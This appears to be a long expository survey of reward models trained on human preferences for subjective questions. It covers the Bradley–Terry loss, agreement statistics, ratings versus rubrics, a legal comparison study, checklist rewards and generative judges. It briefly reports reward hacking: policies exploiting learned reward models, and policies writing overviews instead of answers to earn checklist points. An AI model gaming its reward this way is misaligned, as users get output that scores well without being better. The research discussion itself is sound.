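# Reward models trained on human preferences for scoring subjective reasoning

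## What a preference-trained reward model is and which questions need one

A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict which of two answers people would prefer. After training, it can score answers that no person has read. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use reward models to compare answers and to train language models to give better ones. Reward models matter most for questions that have no answer key, because a simpler method will often do when there is one.

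Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most total good, and asks for the best objection to it. One reply disputes the idea that only consequences count, using the trolley problem, a family of cases in which our verdict on an act seems to depend on more than how many people die. Another is that the theory has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Nobody can look up which reply is better, but a moral philosopher will still have a view and reasons for it. The trolley reply challenges a more central part of the theory, though it relies on intuition. The point about infinity is hard to dispute but affects only a small part of the theory, and it would lose nearly all its force if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases.

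The example comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, who had experts rate several hundred critiques of this kind. Call a question subjective if it meets the two conditions that they set for what they term conceptual questions:

- There is no realistically accessible correct answer, and no widely accepted method for settling the matter.
- People can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

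The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, fails the first condition because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. The question of whether a chemical causes cancer fails for the same reason. The second condition excludes matters of pure taste, such as whether coriander is pleasant to eat. A subjective question in this sense can therefore have better and worse answers, and even a true one. For example, the question of whether a given AI system is conscious may well have a true answer that nobody can find out.

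Real work mixes the two kinds of question. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting theory, where a proof can show that a set of axioms is inconsistent but not that the axioms capture fairness. Similarly, a clerk can check that the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but deciding whether the memo leads with its strongest argument takes judgement. For a research proposal, the facts may eventually become known, but only years after someone had to decide whether to fund it.

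Cooper and colleagues argue that experts can agree on how good an argument is, even though philosophers have settled few of their big disputes, because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Textbooks teach arguments that both sides of a dispute consider important. In the team's rating exercise, people who disagreed about a conclusion largely agreed on how strong a critique of it was. The exercise had six raters, four of whom also created the dataset, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

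### From judgements to a score

People compare answers to the same question and record which they think is better. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, then trains on those records until it tends to score the preferred answers higher. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula used in this training, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

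The simplest use of a reward model is evaluation. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on training models to ask critical research questions, had 15,500 questions to grade on three criteria. Human grading on that scale was costly and risked errors from fatigue, and the leading commercial language models predicted the human grades poorly, so the project trained a reward model on human annotations and used it as the grader. Another use is selection, known as best-of-n, in which a language model drafts n answers and the reward model keeps the highest-scoring one. The most ambitious use is reinforcement learning, which uses the score to adjust the language model itself, called the policy, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This use also tests the score most severely, since the policy can find ways to raise it without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking.

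The method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Having people reward every action by hand was impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison, and a reward function learned from their choices scored the rest of the system's behavior. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

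One aim of Christiano and colleagues was a method that works on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. That aim explains why the method later suited essays and arguments.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) next applied the three steps to language, using summaries of Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from the smaller trained policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method from one task to nearly everything users might ask a general assistant. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded a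 set of preference pairs. People preferred the outputs of one of the resulting models, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### After programs took over the checking

A program can check answers in mathematics and code more cheaply than a person can. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the policy writes its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, and a rule compares it with the known solution. For competition programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Researchers call these verifiable rewards, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, credits their rise to DeepSeek-R1's success.

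The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever they can validate an answer, and a reward model for questions with no definitive answer, such as creative writing. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. It still used them for general requests, but in the last stage of training it used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

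Training methods moved toward tasks with checkable answers and left subjective work behind, even though much of what people ask for is open-ended. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) describes a widening gap between what models can do on checkable tasks and what they can do elsewhere, and cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended. Generation and brainstorming already made up a similar share, about 57%, of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT.

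Two substitutes for the missing checker have spread. One is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, the result depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking. The other is a reward model trained mostly on machine-generated preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, and describes reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. People verified a small core of these pairs under a strict protocol, but the stage that supplied the great majority of the data involved no human annotation. DeepSeek went further with the reward model that scored helpfulness in R1, using an earlier DeepSeek model to label all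 66,000 pairs. The phrase "trained on human preferences" now covers a good deal of data that no human judged, so anyone relying on a score for expert work should ask whether people or models judged the training data.

All of this assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction by having small language models write several stories for a prompt, compare them pairwise and keep the winner. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the winners better than single drafts, and the advantage grew with the number of drafts. Strictly, this shows that weak models agree with a strong one about which stories are good. A later result from the same work is more persuasive. After a small model was trained on its own comparisons, human evaluators preferred its writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Still, fiction is an awkward stand-in for philosophy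 or law, because more of the disagreement about a story is a matter of taste.

### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the human picked. Random guessing would get 50%. Researchers usually compare accuracy with inter-expert agreement (or inter-rater agreement, if the judges are not experts), which is how often two people who judge the same pair pick the same answer. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched the human choice 66.5% of the time on news summaries, which it had not trained on, while human labelers matched each other 66.9% of the time. For InstructGPT, reward models reached 72.4% on the contractors whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on other contractors, while contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

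The rate at which labelers agree doesn't show whether these reward models had gone as far as they could. If 79% of labelers favour the same answer on every pair, two labelers drawn at random will agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), but a reward model that always finds the majority's choice will match a single labeler 79% of the time. If labelers are instead unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they will also agree about 67% of the time, but no reward model can do better than 67%. Collecting several judgements on each pair could distinguish these cases, but both teams usually paid for only one. Where Stiennon and colleagues did have three labels on a comparison, the majority choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label, so some of the disagreement was evidently noise.

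Pairwise accuracy also counts every error equally. Cooper and colleagues instead weight each error by the gap between the expert's ratings of the two critiques, so a model that ranks a critique rated 0.43 above one rated 0.45 is penalized only 0.02.

Raw agreement misleads in another way when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by asking how far raters exceed the agreement they would reach by luck:

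κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 memos as sound or unsound, and each calls 80 of them sound. They agree on 74 memos, calling 67 sound and 7 unsound. If they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor despite the 74% raw agreement.

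The same 74% indicates stronger agreement on preference pairs. If the order of the two answers is random and raters pick the first about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. On that assumption, the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on each item, averaged over all items. If three experts split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so that item's share is one-third. Chance agreement is calculated from how common each verdict is overall, and both values go into the same formula.

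### What the score might be tracking

These statistics measure how much agreement there is, but not what it is about. A high score might mean that raters would pick the answer, that careful experts would endorse it on reflection, or that it is true.

Training directly targets only the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. The instructions given to raters also affect the model's behavior. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

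Raters' preferences can differ considerably from expert judgement. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in an earlier OpenAI project were satisfied with summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, feedback and a shared chat room, and the labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion apparently removes much of the disagreement between quick judgements. Some of this change may come from people deferring to their colleagues, which is why Cooper and colleagues told their raters to revise a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself.

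Truth has to be tested separately from preference. Ouyang and colleagues did this by counting invented facts and by running TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common falsehoods. A subjective question, by definition, allows no such test of its main conclusion. Better raters with more time can bring a score closer to what careful experts would say, but treating that as progress toward the truth requires assuming that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues make this assumption because people reach philosophical views by weighing arguments. That is a fair description of how people reason, but weak evidence that weighing arguments leads them to the right answer.

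## How expert judgements are turned into a score

Experts can judge an answer by comparing it with another answer, giving it a number, or marking it against a rubric. Training a reward model on each kind of judgement requires different mathematics, and each kind leaves out something the expert knew.

### Comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model treats every answer as having a strength, which is a positive number, and treats an expert's choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that the expert prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

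P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, the expert will choose A 75% of the time. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so reward models work with a score r and set the strength to e^r, which is always positive. Substituting this into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the two scores:

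P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%.

Training looks for scores that make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the sum into a quantity to minimize, called the loss. For one preference pair it is:

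loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how a language model can output a score instead of text. The model reads the question and one answer, and by the last word it has produced a long list of numbers that represents the text. A language model normally uses this list to predict the next word. In a reward model, a small extra layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to give a single score. The same network scores the two answers in a pair separately. Developers commonly go through the training data only once, because repeated passes teach the model the quirks of particular pairs.

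Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the trolley objection to utilitarianism and 0.4 to the objection about infinite amounts of good, and a philosopher prefers the trolley objection. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns the philosopher's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the philosopher had preferred the other objection, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

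The slope of the loss determines which way training moves the scores. Raising the preferred answer's score by a tiny amount reduces the loss by 0.31 (1 − 0.69) times that amount, and lowering the rejected answer's score by the same amount has the same effect. An update therefore pushes the preferred answer's score up as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer's score down. If each score moved by 0.155, half of the slope, they would become 1.355 and 0.245. The gap would then be 1.11, the probability 0.75 and the loss 0.29.

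The push is stronger when the model gave the expert's choice a lower probability. It would have been 0.69 if the philosopher had chosen the other objection, and it falls to about 0.02 once the model scores the expert's choice 4 points above the alternative.

Training adjusts the network's weights. The network uses the same weights to score every answer, so training on one pair also changes the scores of answers that no expert has read. This allows a reward model to generalize, but it can also lead the model to reward irrelevant features such as length.

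The formula makes strong assumptions about experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number for each answer determines them, only the difference between the numbers matters, and judgements are independent of one another, with no effects from individual annotators. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the formula requires each answer to have a fixed true value and the judges' errors to follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve.

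These assumptions can be tested. If an expert prefers A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, they imply that A is nine times as strong as C and that the expert will prefer A to C 90% of the time. Real experts may not behave like this, especially if they compare A with B on originality and B with C on rigour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it yields a simple loss even though it doesn't capture every source of variation in preferences. That seems right, and it means that accuracy on new pairs is better evidence of a reward model's quality than the elegance of its derivation.

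### Why scores for different questions are not comparable

Adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 for the two objections would give the same probability of 0.69 as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The constant added to the scores can also vary by question, since experts compare only answers to the same question. Two reward models could therefore fit every comparison equally well, even if only one of them scores the best critique of utilitarianism above the best critique of some other theory. A network might learn scores that are comparable across questions, but the loss does not require it.

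Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) warn in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores have no set range and make sense only beside the scores of other answers to the same question. One such model from NVIDIA gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on a standard set of test answers. A score of 2 does not mean that an answer is good, because the highest-scoring answer to a question may still be terrible if the others are worse.

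The constant doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which compares drafts that answer the same question. Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem too. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and measured each answer's reward against the others', which removes any constant they share. But if a journal used raw scores to rank submissions on different topics, or a law firm rejected every memo scoring below zero, the results would depend on a constant that training doesn't determine.

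The difference between two answers' scores on the same question determines the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other. Doubling every score would change these probabilities, so the data determine the scale of the scores but not their zero point. If the model is well calibrated, a difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, whatever the question.

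### Recording how much better an answer is

Recording only which answer is better does not distinguish a narrow win from an overwhelming one. Wang and colleagues had annotators say whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better, and coded these as 1, 2 and 3. Annotators could not call the answers equally good, but they could reject both as invalid.

One way to use this information is to subtract a margin m from the gap, a method that the team behind Meta's Llama 2 model introduced:

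loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

With the same scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80 if the philosopher considers the trolley objection slightly better (m = 1), and to 2.31 if she considers it much better (m = 3). The gap between the scores has to exceed the margin before the loss falls below that of a coin flip, so training keeps widening the gap in much-better pairs long after it has nearly stopped doing so in the others.

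Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the ordinary loss by m. A much-better pair then counts as if it appeared three times in the data, but its scores do not have to differ by any particular amount. When the gap between them reaches 3, the push to widen it further is 0.50 with the margin and 0.14 with the multiplier.

In their tests, the model trained with the multiplier scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 preference pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. The model trained with the margin scored 91.5, the same as with the plain loss. These differences are small and come from one general benchmark, so they are weak evidence about philosophy or law. The margin also has the problem of treating "much better" as a gap of three units of score, which the annotators never specified. A gap of three units corresponds to a 95% chance that the higher-scoring response is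 preferred, but an expert might call one argument much better than another while expecting many colleagues to disagree.

Annotators also agreed less on the strength labels than the final dataset might suggest. Between three and five annotators judged most pairs, and their raw agreement was only 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of samples whose average judgement rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Much of this increase was inevitable, because the procedure removes disagreement. That may be sensible if the disagreements are mostly mistakes, but on a subjective question they may be the most informative part of the data.

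### Numerical ratings

Experts can instead rate each answer by itself, say from 0 to 4. The simplest reward model for such data uses regression, which minimizes the squared difference between the predicted rating and the expert's:

loss = (predicted rating − expert's rating)²

Ratings let users compare answers to different questions, because the numbers have a stated meaning. In the dataset Wang and colleagues used, 4 meant perfectly helpful and 0 meant not helpful. A user can therefore discard every answer rated below 3, which would make no sense with Bradley–Terry scores.

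Ratings can hide small differences between answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Ratings also depend on how strict the rater is. If one philosopher habitually gives a point less than another, regression treats the difference either as noise or as information about the answers. Comparisons avoid this problem because a philosopher who is equally strict about both answers will rank them as a lenient colleague would.

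Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same questions and answers, so they could fairly compare training on each. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch. They conclude that the choice of format matters less than making full use of what the annotators recorded. Training the regression model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7, so the two kinds of judgement seem to contain somewhat different information. However, their annotators were contractors judging general requests, and specialists could find one format much more natural than the other.

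When several experts rate an answer, a regression model usually trains on the mean of their ratings. If three experts each give one critique a 3 and give another 4, 4 and 1, both critiques have a mean of 3. The model then learns the same target for both, even though no expert gave the second critique a 3. The mean leaves out the experts' disagreement and the possibility that one of them noticed a flaw the others missed.

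Developers can instead train the model to predict a probability for every possible rating. The target probabilities can come from the spread of the experts' actual ratings. If there is only one rating, developers can put most of the probability on it and some on its neighbours, as one project on philosophical critiques did with a bell curve. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log(predicted probability), weighted by the target probabilities.

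If an expert rates an answer 3 out of 4, two models might both give that rating a 50% chance. The first gives 20% to a rating of 2 and 25% to 4. The second gives those ratings only 3% and 2%, and puts nearly all of the other 50% on 0 and 1. The first model is clearly closer to the expert's rating, but both have a loss of 0.69 if the target gives 100% to 3. If the target instead gives 60% to 3 and 20% each to 2 and 4, the first model's loss is 1.02 and the second's is 1.90.

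Spreading out a single rating also has drawbacks. The developer chose the width of the spread, and the expert may have been much more or less certain than that width suggests. Ratings at the ends of the scale also move inward. With the same weights, a rating of 4, the top of the scale, can spread only to 3. Rescaling the weights to total 100% gives 75% to 4 and 25% to 3, so the mean falls to 3.75. This matters if the aim is to pick out the very best arguments.

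If a reward model represents each answer's quality as a probability distribution, it can predict comparisons by calculating the chance that a draw from answer A's distribution is higher than a draw from answer B's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of this calculation, under particular assumptions about the distributions. A reward model can therefore learn from comparisons and still represent uncertainty about each answer.

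### Rubric marks

Most simply, a weighted average turns the marks on a rubric's criteria into a score:

score = (w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here m is the mark on a criterion, often 0 or 1, and w is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics also deduct points for errors.

A rubric's weights determine how much a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another, and somebody has to choose them before seeing the work to be scored. Suppose a rubric for a memo on resisting a subpoena gives 3 points for finding the right procedural rule, 2 for stating the deadline and 4 for leading with the strongest objection, and deducts 3 for an invented citation. One memo finds the rule and states the deadline but leaves its strongest objection until late, so it scores 5 out of 9. Another finds the rule and leads with the strongest objection, but omits the deadline and includes an invented citation,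 so it scores 4. A partner might well prefer the second memo, because adding a date and deleting a citation is much quicker than restructuring the argument.

Fixed weights also waste points on criteria that don't separate the answers. If every memo states the right rule, those 3 points do nothing to rank them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) addresses this with a statistical method from exams, which gives each question a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A network predicts both quantities from the text of each criterion. Policies trained on the resulting reward had a shorter median answer than a standard baseline in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy. Averaged over the datasets, the medians were between 11% and 48% lower, depending on the policy. This fits the suspicion that longer answers have more chances to collect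 points under ordinary rubrics.

### What happened when lawyers tried both methods

Testing whether comparisons or rubrics measure quality better is hard because each method partly defines quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by creating legal work whose intended quality they knew. They believe their dataset is the first public one in an expert field for which the same pool of experts used both methods on the same tasks.

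The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen involved transactions, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and 14 involved litigation, such as drafting replies to the arguments in a summary judgment brief. For each task, the team instructed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs that were excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The team generated 50 versions at each level so that the results would not depend on a single draft.

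Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience then judged the outputs. Eleven came from two large American firms, and the rest came through the data company Snorkel AI. On each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did. Yang and colleagues pooled the comparisons on each task with a Bradley–Terry model and averaged the rubric scores, then measured how well each ranking matched the intended one. The mean rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. On single judgements, lawyers favoured the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons and gave it the higher rubric score 54.2%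 of the time, counting ties as half. The 95% confidence interval for this difference was 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.7.

The two correlations make the difference look larger than it is. A ranking of three levels without ties can have a correlation of only 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 with the intended order, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Pooling the judgements also hides how often individual lawyers were wrong. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Yang and colleagues make the same general point and say that the win rate is the better guide to individual judgements. A firm that asks one lawyer for one comparison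 should expect the right answer about 67% of the time, and less often if the drafts are closer in quality.

Averaging the lawyers' rubric scores did little to bring them in line with the intended quality levels. The average scores ranked the good outputs above the intermediate ones on 60% of tasks, and the excellent outputs above the good ones on 53%. Adding more lawyers would not necessarily help, because averaging reduces random error but does not correct any mismatch between the rubric and the intended levels.

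Length is a more serious problem. The higher-quality output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 further comparisons. They kept each excellent output but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent output, using the same model and quality setting. The lawyers preferred the excellent output in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

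To interpret the drop, they assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage due to everything except length and L is the advantage due to length, then:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

win rate after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these equations gives about 13 percentage points for L and 7 for Q, so about 66% of the original advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the excellent output would win 57% of the time, slightly more than the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the follow-up used fewer lawyers and no pairs of good and intermediate outputs, and nobody made a similar correction to the rubric scores.

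Yang and colleagues caution that this need not be a bias. A thorough legal memo has to cover exceptions and edge cases, which takes space, and the longer versions of the weaker outputs may have been more useful. Their estimate of the share of the advantage unrelated to length is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 57%. Still, a lawyer who usually picked the longer document would have done well in the main experiment, and quickly, so length might also explain part of the time saving.

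The quality levels are open to question. An output is labelled "excellent" because a model was instructed to make it excellent, and when the team checked the levels with GPT-5.4, it preferred excellent outputs to good ones in only 69 of 100 cases. All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. The team tested mixed profiles with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparisons still led by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged that set.

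Another slight worry is that the most senior lawyers recovered the intended order least well. Those with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher-quality output in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The senior group was small, and its members may have been less careful. But they may also have valued something other than what the prompt produced. If so, a method that recovers the intended order may not be the one that best captures expertise.

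The test of the rubrics was not ideal either. Harvey's experts had written them before the study, and some had as few as two criteria. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the lawyers often gave the same points to outputs of different levels. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. A rubric with more criteria on judgement and nuance might have done better.

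Including deductions in a rubric's total can also change how it ranks outputs. When GPT-5.4 did the marking, better outputs earned more positive points but also lost more in deductions. Its average scores ranked excellent outputs above intermediate ones on 37% of tasks with deductions included, and on 83% without them. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

JudgmentBench therefore gives good evidence that comparisons are faster than rubrics and that these particular rubrics separated these outputs poorly, but much weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality better in general.

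### The case for rubrics

Rubrics have advantages that a test of rankings cannot measure. A client who disputes a score can see which criterion the memo failed and contest it, which isn't possible when the score comes from a thousand pooled comparisons. If the law changes, an expert can edit one line of a rubric, whereas a preference dataset may need new judgements. Once experts have written a rubric, a language model can apply it to any number of answers. Yang and colleagues accept much of this and suggest that rubrics may remain useful for diagnosis even where comparisons rank better.

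Rubrics may also be better for training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a checklist for each instruction and gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. It first saw answers of varying quality, so that the items covered ways answers actually failed. The same model then scored pairs of answers on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contained a certain word, they averaged in the program's result.

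The researchers used the weighted total to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same way but used two leading preference-trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the better answers. They trained another copy on judgements the large model made without a checklist.

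| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Large model, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Using the large model as a judge without the checklist gave worse results on every benchmark, so the benefit did not come merely from having a capable judge. Still, the paper's title overstates the result. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer satisfies explicit requirements, which is very close to what a checklist rewards. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which measure general helpfulness, Skywork produced the better policy, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.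 Subjective questions seem more like general requests than like explicit requirements such as using three commas, although a legal memo contains some of both.

The preference-trained models were also better at predicting preferences. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist scores. Yet the checklist gave more consistent gains in training, so high pairwise accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that a score will train a good policy.

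Checklists also have practical problems. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response. Marking also took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using only five scores per item cut the time by 55%, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent, especially for requirements about content and situation. The requirements that take the most judgement may therefore need the most computing time to mark.

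Rubrics and comparisons can be combined. The checklist method turned its marks into preference pairs before training, and comparisons can also be used to improve rubrics. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a fixed rubric may be incomplete from the start or become obsolete as a policy improves. Their method compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria for errors or merits that the rubric missed. It improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone. Those gains came on general benchmarks and a set of science questions, but the approach suits expert work well, since a lawyer who prefers the memo with the lower rubric score has probably noticed something the rubric left out.

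## Reward models that write out reasons or criteria before judging

A preference pair records which answer an expert preferred but not why. A philosopher might prefer the trolley objection to utilitarianism over the infinity objection because it challenges a more central part of the theory. But the trolley objection may also be longer and more fluent, and the pair would look the same if the philosopher had preferred it for those reasons. A scalar reward model, which outputs one number for each answer, has to infer from many such pairs which differences matter.

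Numerical scores can express any consistent ranking, but a scalar reward model doesn't explain its scores. It also can't work through an answer before scoring it, for example by checking whether an objection still applies if the claim is limited to finite cases. Generative reward models try to solve both problems by writing an assessment before they give a verdict.

### From two answers to a verdict

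A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text. It usually works like this:

1. It reads the question, both answers and an instruction to compare them.
2. It writes a critique, which might discuss each answer's strengths and errors.
3. It writes a verdict, which is either the label of the better answer or a score for each.
4. In training, a program compares the verdict with the human's choice and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

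The model can first learn to write critiques by imitation. The loss that Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, give for this has two parts:

loss = −log P(critique | input) − log P(human's choice | input and critique)

The first part falls as the model becomes more likely to write the example critique, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to give the right verdict after that critique. Example critiques are expensive because someone has to write them. GRAM-R² therefore used about 40,500 of them to train a second model, which writes a justification when given a pair and the known preference. That model then supplied reasons for a million pairs that had only labels.

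Reinforcement learning doesn't need example critiques. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of the two objections to utilitarianism, and six end with a verdict for the one the philosopher preferred. If a matching verdict earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, the average reward is 0.75, so the six are 0.25 above average and the other two are 0.75 below. Training makes the six more likely and the two less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight verdicts are the same, the differences are zero and that pair provides no training signal.

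### What the 81.8% result covers

Generative reward models achieved an impressive result on WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored texts from 0 to 3. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly. The aim was to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect.

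The texts in each pair seem to have been only loosely matched on length. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be nearly equal if the two texts in every pair were about the same length.

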